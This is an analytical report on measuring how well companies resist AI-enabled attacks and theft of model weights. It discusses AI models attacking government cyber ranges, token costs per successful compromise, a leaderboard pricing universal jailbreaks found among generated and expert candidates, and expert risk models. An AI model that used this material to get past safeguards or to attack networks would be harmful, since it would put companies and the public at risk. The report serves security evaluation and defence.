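Hardly anyone can afford enough human red teams to trace a whole compromise curve, but an AI model can attack the same network as often as a tester will pay for. Before each run, the tester resets the network and restarts the model with no memory of earlier runs. AI companies charge by the token, so the tester knows what each run cost. The compromise curve for that model and network is the share of runs that had succeeded by each level of spending, such as $50 or $100.

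The AI attacker doesn't learn between runs and the network doesn't change, which avoids two problems with tests that use human attackers. But every copy of a model has the same abilities and blind spots, so 20 runs measure how well one attacker does rather than how well 20 different attackers do.

### Success and token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, and Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, each measured such curves on their own private tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens per attempt to its maximum of 50 million, models solved about another 8% of its tasks.

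Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is 4.6 doublings, each adding 5.4 points. If the trend continued, a 60% success rate would take about 2.4 billion tokens. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million limit, so a run of that size would cost only about $500.

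An attacker might do better with many short attempts than with one long one. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget per attempt is too small for attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A sensible attacker would stop each attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

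In AISI's example, 50 million tokens would allow 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 30% for a single long attempt. But the 5% is an average over many tasks. If the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, which is possible, 25 attempts are no better than one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a budget into separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, as a hacker does, although that analysis left out the hacking tasks. A defender needs the curve relating attack success to spending for its own system, rather than an average over other systems.

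McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how a model's ability varies with the amount of computation allowed, instead of reporting a single score. Results at large computing budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and results at small budgets show how many other people could do the same.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can run and count attacks. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. A full attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish them.

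In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, each limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Progress was still rising at the token limit, so the runs don't show how well the model would do with more tokens.

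Ten runs also give a wide 95% confidence interval for the success rate, from 7% to 65%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version finished 6 runs out of 10. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

The average number of steps completed is a more stable measure, but it isn't a probability of compromise, because an attacker who completes 22 of the 32 steps may still steal nothing. AISI also notes that the range had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

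### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that it took five months to design, build and secure, that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it:

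| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The costs also give a rough curve of success rate against money spent. The fastest run cost about $50, so at least one run in 12 succeeded for that much, and half had succeeded by about $168. The true success rate at $168 is uncertain, since 6 successes in 12 runs are compatible with anything from 21% to 79%.

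Both median costs are below $1,000, the most that RAND's amateur attackers (OC1) can spend. But these are marginal costs for someone who already has the model, and three conditions of the test made the attack easier than a real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with cyber attacks.
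- No security team was watching the network.
- A setup error gave the model a head start, in the form of extra access to the network.

Because the models started with extra access, their success doesn't show that an outsider could have reached the point where they began. The extra access would have mattered less if the models had failed, since outsiders without it would probably fail too.

The lack of a security team may matter more. Suppose defenders had a 10% chance of noticing the attack in each hour. The attack would then go unnoticed 1% of the time if it took 42.6 hours, 20% if it took 15.4 hours, and 57% if it was as fast as the quickest run. The 10% is invented, but the example shows that a faster model is more dangerous even if it costs the same and succeeds just as often on an unwatched network.

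There is some evidence that models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI and Irregular used different targets, so a network that one evaluator considers well secured may be much easier to attack than a network that another considers well secured.

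### The price of defeating safeguards

Most people who want to use a commercial AI model to attack a company must first find a jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published a leaderboard that ranks models by how much a reliable jailbreak costs to find. The leaderboard concerns misuse through a model's ordinary interface, which RAND's security levels don't cover, but it is a rare example of a security rating in dollars.

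For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak methods into 1,000 random candidates, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. They then tried the candidates on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it got real help with at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

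They calculated the cost in two ways. The simpler way divides the money spent on random candidates by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which is Irregular's cost per success. The other estimates what one attacker would spend to find a single jailbreak and confirm that it works. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, tests the survivors on about 100 requests, and stops at the first that passes. In outline:

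cost = price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate.

The number of candidates includes a correction for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten different tricks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Simple average cost | Cost for one attacker, cyber | Cost for one attacker, biological |
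|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $206 | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranking of models by jailbreak cost is more reliable than the dollar figures. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost model, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker who skips the quick first test would spend $954 instead of $206 on Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, and $6,200 instead of $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, apparently using the simple average. It also describes the $58 jailbreak as working in every domain, although the technical report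 counts jailbreaks that work in at least one domain and reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The attacker's skill also affects the price. About 6% of the random candidates worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Timm and colleagues state that their prices assume an attacker who has their toolkit, so the prices are useful for comparing models but don't show what attackers without it would pay.

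These prices can't simply be added to the $168 for Zero Energy, because FAR.AI tested written answers to single requests rather than whole attacks, and it tested earlier models. Still, an attacker can choose which model to use, so the price of misuse depends on the weakest safeguards among sufficiently capable models, not the strongest on the market.

### What "held" means

FAR.AI announced that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". The figure of "over $14,200" for these models is calculated from an upper confidence bound on the attack success rate, not measured directly. With no successes among 1,000 random candidates, the bound is about 0.3%, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would have to try at least 333 candidates on average to succeed.

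The floor therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the model. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many candidates and still found nothing, the floor would have risen to about $28,400 without any change in the safeguards. All 12 combinations of model and domain with no universal jailbreak have the same floor, so it can't be used to rank them. A jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 might cost $15,000 or $15 million, or might not exist.

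Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k", but their formula gives an average cost. If the average cost of a successful attack were exactly $14,200, someone who spent $1,420 would still have about a 10% chance of success. The estimate also covers only the kinds of jailbreak they tested. They left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more but can work particularly well against the best-defended models.

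### From a test range to a developer's network

These tests measure how one attacker does against a fixed target, but a developer needs to know how its own network and security team would do against everyone who might attack in a year.

A developer can get some of this evidence by running the same kind of test on a copy of its own network. Thirty runs with a budget of $1,000 each would cost at most $30,000, plus the cost of the copy. Thirty human red teams would cost far more. If all 30 runs failed, the upper confidence bound on the attacking model's success rate at that budget would be 9.5%. The developer could also have its security team defend the copy during some of the runs, since AISI's ranges lack active defenders.

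The result would apply only to the model tested. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it completed. No number of failed runs by the older model could have ruled out the newer model's success, just as a weak red team's failures don't show that a strong one would fail.

Attackers can also make many more attempts when runs are cheap. The $10 million budget of an OC4 operation would pay for almost 60,000 runs at $168 each. If each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Real runs wouldn't be independent, and a security team would notice thousands of attacks unless the attacker first tried them on a copy of the victim's software.

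Drew Breunig concluded from AISI's results on Mythos Preview that to secure a system, its defenders must spend more tokens on finding flaws than attackers will, as summarised by Willison (2026). This is a reasonable warning about software that both sides can search, but it treats every flaw as equally useful to both. That isn't quite right, because a defender who fixes a flaw removes it for all attackers, while an attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. Spending more tokens on finding flaws also doesn't protect a system from an engineer who takes a bribe.

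### When an attack becomes a hundred times cheaper

AI attacks are getting cheaper quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring.

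The price of a success depends on both the price of a run and how far the model gets. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, so the price of that level of performance roughly halved. DeepSeek V4-Pro's runs cost about one-seventieth as much as Opus's, but that is a 70-fold saving only if DeepSeek V4-Pro gets equally far.

If the price of every attack on a system falls a hundredfold, an attacker with $10,000 (the OC2 limit) has the same chance of success that an attacker with $1 million (the OC3 limit) had before. On the compromise curve, the new probability at budget b is the old probability at 100b, so the whole curve shifts towards smaller budgets.

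A developer might have described the system in any of three ways before the fall:

| Claim | After the fall |
|---|---|
| "An attacker with $1 million will probably fail" | No longer supported, but still justified for $10,000 |
| "Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates" | No longer supported, and nothing in the wording shows how far protection has fallen |
| "Has adopted every measure in the SL3 benchmark" | Still true, but the measures stop fewer attackers |

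The claim in dollars is the easiest to correct. If it has a date, anyone who knows that prices have since fallen by a factor of 100 can divide the figure by 100. The claim about syndicates can't be updated this way. A syndicate still has ten people and $1 million, but that money now buys an attack that used to cost $100 million, and the developer never tested the system against an attack on that scale.

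A rating by attacker type keeps the focus on the attackers the developer is worried about. If a regulator requires protection from syndicates, the developer has to strengthen its defences as attacks get cheaper. A requirement that an attack cost at least $1 million has the same effect only if someone keeps measuring the cost. If the regulator accepts an outdated measurement, the system can pass even after the cost has fallen to $10,000.

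RAND's categories combine a type of attacker with a budget, but as prices fall, the same budget buys a more capable attack. One person with $10,000 is still OC2 by staff and budget, but can now mount an attack that used to take an OC3 operation. A company that categorises attackers by what they can do would have to move this person up to OC3. A company that categorises them by budget would have to make its SL2 defences as strong as its SL3 defences used to be.

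The effect on a system's level also depends on where it starts, because the gaps between RAND's budgets are unequal. These systems each just meet their level before the fall:

| Level before | Budget it withstands before | Budget it withstands after | Highest level it still clearly meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | $10,000 | $100 | None |
| SL3 | $1 million | $10,000 | SL2 |
| SL4 | $10 million | $100,000 | SL2 |
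| SL5 | $1 billion | $10 million | SL4 |

The SL4 system loses two levels and the SL3 system loses one, although both attacks became cheaper by the same factor. A developer that knows only the levels can't predict how many each system will lose.

The table assumes that AI makes every method of attack cheaper, but it may make only some of them cheaper. The cheapest attack on the hypothetical company was a $2 million bribe, while new exploits cost $3 million. If only the exploits became a hundred times cheaper, the cheapest attack would cost $30,000. If the bribe had originally cost $20,000, the cheapest attack would still cost $20,000.

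## Probabilities estimated by experts and models

Nobody can count enough attacks by intelligence services on AI companies to calculate how often they succeed. A security team that wants a probability of success has to estimate it from expert judgement or a statistical model of past incidents.

### Structured expert elicitation

Researchers who need numbers from experts usually follow a fixed procedure called structured elicitation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate how much AI helps attackers. The paper covers AI misuse, but the same procedure would work for weight theft.

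Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to the study took part. For each quantity, such as the chance that a ransomware gang gets into a small company's network, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those limits. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and each answered again on their own. This kind of procedure, called a Delphi study, lets experts learn from each other without having to agree on a group answer.

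One ransomware scenario required each expert to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which comes to 50 sets of estimates. Murray and colleagues estimated that the process takes weeks or months, and they shortened the list of quantities by skipping steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

A whole attack is hard to judge at once, so analysts often ask for the probability of each step and combine them in an attack tree. If the attacker needs every step, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. If either of two independent routes, A and B, is enough, the probability that the attack succeeds is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

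Consider a hypothetical theft with four steps, each of which experts have placed in a 20-point band:

| Step | Band | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Take over an employee's account | 40–60% | 50% |
| Reach the servers that hold the weights | 40–60% | 50% |
| Get permission to read the weights | 60–80% | 70% |
| Copy them out before anyone intervenes | 20–40% | 30% |

Multiplying the midpoints of the experts' bands gives 5.25%. Even if every band is right, the product could be anywhere from 1.9%, using the bottom of each band, to 11.5%, using the top.

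Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably aren't, because a team that is good at one step tends to be good at the others. Suppose half of the teams that might attack are strong, with chances of 80%, 80%, 95% and 55% on the four steps, and half are weak, with chances of 20%, 20%, 45% and 5%. The averages are the same midpoints as before. But a team that has completed the first step is more likely to be a strong one, which raises its chances on the second:

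| Step | Average over all teams | Average over teams that completed the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 68% |
| 3 | 70% | 92% |
| 4 | 30% | 54% |
| **All four** | **5%** | **17%** |

The correct probability is 17%. With even stronger correlation, it approaches 30%, the chance if every team that can manage the hardest step can also manage the other three. Dependence can also lower the probability. If taking over an account usually alerts the defenders, later steps become harder and the overall probability could fall below 5%.

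Analysts can avoid the error by estimating how likely each step is, given that the earlier steps have worked. They can then multiply these probabilities without assuming independence. They can also use such estimates to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it.

Murray and colleagues used Bayesian networks for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. They decided against attack trees because a tree describes one computer network, and data are sparse at that level of detail. A detailed tree might also need more estimates than experts could supply. They instead asked experts about broad stages, such as getting in and moving between computers, and had them assume that the previous stage had succeeded. Assuming only this is enough if nobody can complete a stage without completing all the earlier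 ones. But their stages don't have to follow the order of the attack, so the estimates may still miss some correlation between stages.

The same multiplication would be wrong for RAND's feasibility scores, which also come in 20-point bands, because RAND told its experts to include the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks that a vector requires. If the 30% for copying the weights were a RAND score, it would already allow for the difficulty of getting to them, and multiplying it by the probabilities of the earlier steps would count that difficulty twice. For the same reason, if three vectors each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed could be well above 1 in 125.

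### Loss models

A probability of compromise doesn't tell a company how much to spend on preventing it. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), the method that Jack Jones created, therefore estimates the loss in money. In its simplest form:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success.

With two attempts a year, a 5% chance of success and a loss of $300 million per success, the expected loss is $30 million a year. At 17%, it is $102 million, so the mistake about correlation would make the company underestimate its expected loss by more than two-thirds. The loss per success is probably the hardest of these three numbers to estimate for model weights. A company can add up its training costs and lost sales, but much of the harm from a stolen model might fall on other people.

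Murray and colleagues used a similar formula, with separate estimates for the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about this kind of modelling, objected that the factors affect each other. Attacks become more common when they are profitable, and defenders spend more when they lose a lot of money. The commenter thought it might be more informative to ask experts to estimate the total damage directly. This avoids errors from multiplying the factors together, but makes it harder to find out why two experts disagree.

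The human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the model's.

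In the scenario with a top-priority state operation, the calculation implied that access to the AI of late 2025 would make the attackers less dangerous. This was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly because its ranges for attackers with AI were narrower and more symmetrical than those for attackers without it. Rare, very large losses can dominate an average, so a range that leaves them out can lower the estimate of risk even if nobody believes that the attackers have become weaker. For example, a 90% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $100 million average $10.9 million, but leaving out the rare case gives $1 million. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

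### Predicting exploitation from past incidents

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a model, not expert judgment, to estimate each day the probability that someone will exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. Its estimates are the best tested in this field because they can be checked against thousands of flaws every month.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe the third version in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They trained it on 192,035 published flaws and 6.4 million records of a particular flaw being exploited on a particular day. About 6.4% of the flaws appeared in those records between July 2016 and the end of 2022. The model uses 1,477 inputs for each flaw, including its age, its vendor, words in its description, mentions on Twitter, whether anyone has published code to exploit it, and the ratings that make up its CVSS score.

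The developers score how well EPSS ranks flaws by combining precision, the share of flagged flaws that attackers go on to exploit, with recall, the share of exploited flaws that the system flagged. A perfect ranking scores 1. The third version scored 0.779, compared with 0.429 for the second, and Jacobs and colleagues calculated that it could cut the work of patching critical flaws to an eighth of what a comparable CVSS-based strategy requires. In May 2026, the fourth version scored 0.514 and the fifth 0.633 on the same data, where random guessing would score about 0.025, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The tests of the third and fifth versions used different data, so the fifth's lower score doesn't mean that the system has got worse since 2023.

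A good ranking doesn't guarantee good probabilities. If EPSS doubled every probability below 50%, those flaws would stay in the same order but the numbers would be wrong. Probabilities are calibrated if about 20% of the flaws rated at 20% are later exploited, and likewise for other values. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reports that the first version, which predicted exploitation within a year of publication, was "fairly well-calibrated". It rated 76% of flaws at 2% or less, and half of the flaws that attackers did exploit had received 5.7% or less. This is compatible with good calibration, since about 100 of every 10,000 flaws rated at 1% should be exploited.

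EPSS estimates the chance that sensors somewhere in the world will detect an attempt to exploit a flaw, not the chance that a given company loses its weights. If a company has 50 unpatched flaws rated at 2% each, and they are independent, the chance that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit at least one of them in the next 30 days is 64%. The target may be another company, or the attempt may fail. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS doesn't account for an organisation's own defences or the harm an exploit would do. EPSS also can't score a flaw that nobody has published, so it leaves out the zero-days that a state would be most likely to use.

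Outsiders can't fully check how EPSS gets its results either, because its developers don't share the data or code. A member of the group that advises on EPSS called the process "opaque" when writing for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. But anyone can download the daily scores and compare them with what happens, which would be much harder to do with a yearly probability of weight theft.

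### Demands for numbers in AI safety frameworks

Several research groups want AI companies to adopt numerical thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. One criterion was whether a company sets a quantitative threshold for containment, meaning security against the theft of its models, and only two of the twelve scored above zero on it.

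Google DeepMind, one of those two, got 50% for citing RAND's security levels and linking them to what its models can do. RAND's levels include figures for attackers' budgets and staff but no probability that the defences will hold, so they are only loosely a quantitative threshold. A testable threshold would be closer to "less than a 10% chance that an OC3 operation copies the weights within a year". Stelling and colleagues give a similar example for safeguards against misuse, a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and found that no company had set such a threshold.

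Stelling and colleagues' own percentages are partly ordinal. They give a policy 25% on a criterion if it is "partially addressed" and 50% if it is "moderately addressed", then take weighted averages. Anthropic's overall 34% and OpenAI's 33% are too close to rank, since the order could change if "partially" were worth 30%. The large gaps are more reliable, and the researchers published the reasoning behind every score.

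Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. They also propose Bayesian networks, using phishing as their example. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours as a threshold that regulators can enforce. They add that a forecast of ten times as much damage is much easier to refute than a forecast of "significantly" more. However, both groups are mainly concerned with what criminals and states do with AI. The theft of frontier weights, unlike cybercrime, does not produce many incidents each year to compare with a forecast.

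### Forecasts of weight theft

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the detailed *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop, predicts how well the leading American and Chinese companies will protect their weights. Dean says the forecast extends RAND's definition of the security levels, but it also changes their meaning, because each level now requires a 95% chance of preventing the corresponding attacker from stealing the weights in under two months.

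This standard specifies the probability and the period that RAND left out. It is much stricter than "likely" for a single attempt, but less strict than it looks over a longer time. If a new attempt starts every two months and the attempts are independent, a company that just meets the standard has a 74% chance of preventing theft of its weights for a year and a 54% chance for two years. Greenblatt wanted 80–90% over two years. The two-month limit is also shorter than some of the attacks RAND describes, since an OC4 operation can last a year and an OC5 operation several years. Dean may mean only the time spent copying the weights, because the forecast also lists how many terabytes a month a thief would have to move.

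Dean then uses decimal levels. The leading American company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain, goes from 2.2 in December 2024 to 3.3 in December 2026 and 5 a year later. Its Chinese rival starts at 0.5, although RAND's scale starts at 1. Neither RAND's definitions nor Dean's cover fractions of a level. The decimals may just be there to smooth the line on a graph, and Dean also gives a version rounded down to whole levels.

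That version puts OpenBrain at level 3 in December 2026. The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. This seems to support the forecast but isn't conclusive, because nothing in the press accounts suggests that the reviewers tested for a 95% chance of success.

Dean drew partly on polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants (78%) agreed that a state "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030. The 78% is the share of participants who agreed, which can differ from the average probability they would give. If those 21 people each gave theft a 60% chance and the other six gave it a 40% chance, the average would be 56%. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they may worry about theft more than other experts do.

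In a later poll, ten people gave probabilities. On average, they gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would discover a theft by a state within a month, and a 41.5% chance that a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, would meet SL5 before 2028. If one of the ten had answered 50% instead of 40%, the average would have risen by a full percentage point, so the digit after the decimal point is meaningless. Dean adjusted both figures upwards to fit a scenario with faster AI progress, and explained why.

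### Calibration and disagreement

Critics accuse such numbers of false precision, and rounding them would not fully answer the criticism. There are too few known cases of weight theft to tell whether the experts' estimates are well calibrated.

Murray and colleagues could test only whether their nine experts' confidence was consistent with how much they disagreed. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should be less sure and give a wider range. The test used a correlation that would be 1 for an expert who always did this. It averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly allowed for the disagreement. One expert estimated that, on one quantity, an AI-assisted attacker would do a third as well as the unassisted attacker described in the instructions, apparently because the expert overlooked the figure given there. Even a high correlation wouldn't have shown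 that the experts were right, since all nine could be far from the truth.

Experts also disagree most where companies most need an estimate. RAND reports that its experts agreed much more about what was feasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers than for OC4 and OC5. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and the recruitment of spies. A single score for a state's chance of placing an agent therefore hides more disagreement than a score for guessing passwords. Incident data wouldn't settle these disagreements, because many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A model trained on public cases would underestimate how common such attacks are.

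Supporters of numbers reply that this uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes down a probability, and that a probability at least lets people examine it. In the four-step theft, an analyst can change one assumption at a time and see how far the answer moves:

| What changes | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Step 1 or step 2, from 40% to 60% | 4.2% to 6.3% |
| Step 3, from 60% to 80% | 4.5% to 6.0% |
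| Step 4, from 20% to 40% | 3.5% to 7.0% |
| Correlation between steps, from none to the maximum | 5% to 30% |

This sensitivity analysis suggests that the company should first find out whether the same attackers tend to succeed at every step, then test how well it can stop the copying. Better estimates of the other three steps would matter less. The company could not set these priorities from the statement "theft is unlikely" alone.

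Using ranges also helps, but it can repeat the original mistake. An analyst could have a computer pick a random value from each range, multiply the four values, and repeat this thousands of times. About 90% of the results would fall between 3% and 8%. Multiplying the four lowest values and then the four highest gives a wider range, 2% to 12%, because in the random picks high values for some steps tend to cancel out low values for others. If one over-optimistic expert supplied all four ranges, the errors wouldn't cancel. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking all the values in each run from the same expert.

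Supporters also want to score forecasts against outcomes. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for theft and 0 for no theft. Lower scores are better, so someone who gave theft a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. One score is little evidence of an expert's skill, but a company could ask its experts to forecast many smaller events, such as whether the next red team will take over an employee's account. Experts who do badly on those forecasts deserve less trust when they estimate the chance of theft, although doing well wouldn't show that they understand state attackers.

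Test results can also help choose between estimates. Ten independent attempts would all fail 60% of the time if each had a 5% chance of success, but only 16% of the time if each had a 17% chance. Ten failures would favour the 5% estimate, which is the one without correlation, by almost four to one, provided the red teams resemble the attackers in the estimate.

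## Why security strength has resisted reliable measurement

Experts who estimate the chance of weight theft have almost no known thefts to check their estimates against. Researchers have tried since the early 1980s to measure how well computer systems resist attack, but they have seldom shown that their measurements are accurate, even though break-ins at ordinary companies are far more common than weight thefts.

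### Reviews of security metrics

Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, reviewed 90 papers from 1981 to 2008 that quantify security, and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes (2015), in *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods*, list the assumptions Verendel looked for: that events such as break-ins are independent, that a system stays the same over time and in different environments, and that describing its parts is enough to describe the whole. Most of the methods relied on assumptions that didn't fit the system and weren't supported by data. Many came from other fields, such as reliability engineering, where no one is deliberately trying to cause failures.

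Only a minority of the papers used real data to test their methods. Even these mostly showed how to apply a method, not whether its numbers matched the security of the system. The exceptions were papers that modelled software flaws. Other reviews had similar results:

| Review | What it covered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 review | 57 metrics from eight works | Data supported one of the metrics |
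| Verendel | 90 papers | The validity of most methods was unclear |
| A review that extended Verendel's | 43 papers | No data showed that the metrics tracked what they were meant to measure |
| Miani and colleagues | 57 papers | Most tried to measure whole networks or organisations, but attempts at validation were more common for narrow targets |

Verendel concluded that nobody had shown security to be measurable, not that it can't be measured. Shostack objected in his post *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* that the hypothesis that security can be quantified was too broad to test. Nobody can represent "health" correctly with a number either, but doctors measure many useful aspects of it. A commenter who signed as Cormac predicted that repeating the review in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion.

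For whole systems, that prediction has held up. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, called progress on metrics slow. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) still cites Verendel for the view that validity is largely unclear, but it does not attempt validation itself, so it is weak evidence about newer work. Measurement has gone better for narrow targets. The developers of EPSS can compare thousands of forecasts with what attackers did, which no one could do for most of the methods Verendel reviewed.

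A narrow success can still mislead people who take it for a broad one. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a high benchmark score for sorting attacks from normal activity is not the same as detecting intrusions in a company. It also warns against having the same experts supply a model's inputs and check its outputs. If a security team estimates every step of an attack tree and then finds the total plausible, that judgment is not an independent check on the estimates.

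### Attackers who adapt

Past break-ins help predict future ones only if attackers keep behaving the same way, but attackers change their methods when defenders do. If a company blocks deceptive emails, the people who sent them may try bribery instead. Bridge engineers also face hostile conditions, as Herley and van Oorschot note, but storms don't change in response to stronger bridges.

The computer scientist Jose Such and colleagues assessed Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic protections, using 200 software flaws drawn at random. They found that 137 of the flaws could have affected four hypothetical companies, and that the scheme's measures fully or partly dealt with all but two of these (98.5%). Someone who picked one of the 137 at random would nearly always fail, but a real attacker looks for a flaw that still works. Woods and Seymour, who discuss the study in *Evidence-based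 cybersecurity policy?* (2024), therefore expect the scheme to stop well below 98.5% of real attacks.

Security measurements go out of date as attackers adapt, but some last much longer than others. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that attackers usually lose something by changing methods, and that probabilities are very useful in practice once a model includes realistic limits on attackers' money and knowledge. Woods and Seymour add that fixing known flaws quickly has been good advice for decades. Herley and van Oorschot argue that security can be studied scientifically despite the presence of adversaries, since biologists and military planners also deal with adversaries.

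The recent pace is less reassuring for weight protection. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra.

### Unknown routes

A system is only as strong as its least protected route of attack, so measuring only the known routes gives an upper limit on its strength. In 2010, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, made the related point that attack methods nobody has observed can't contribute to a metric (quoted by Herley and van Oorschot). The National Research Council objected to probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear weapons sites partly on the same grounds.

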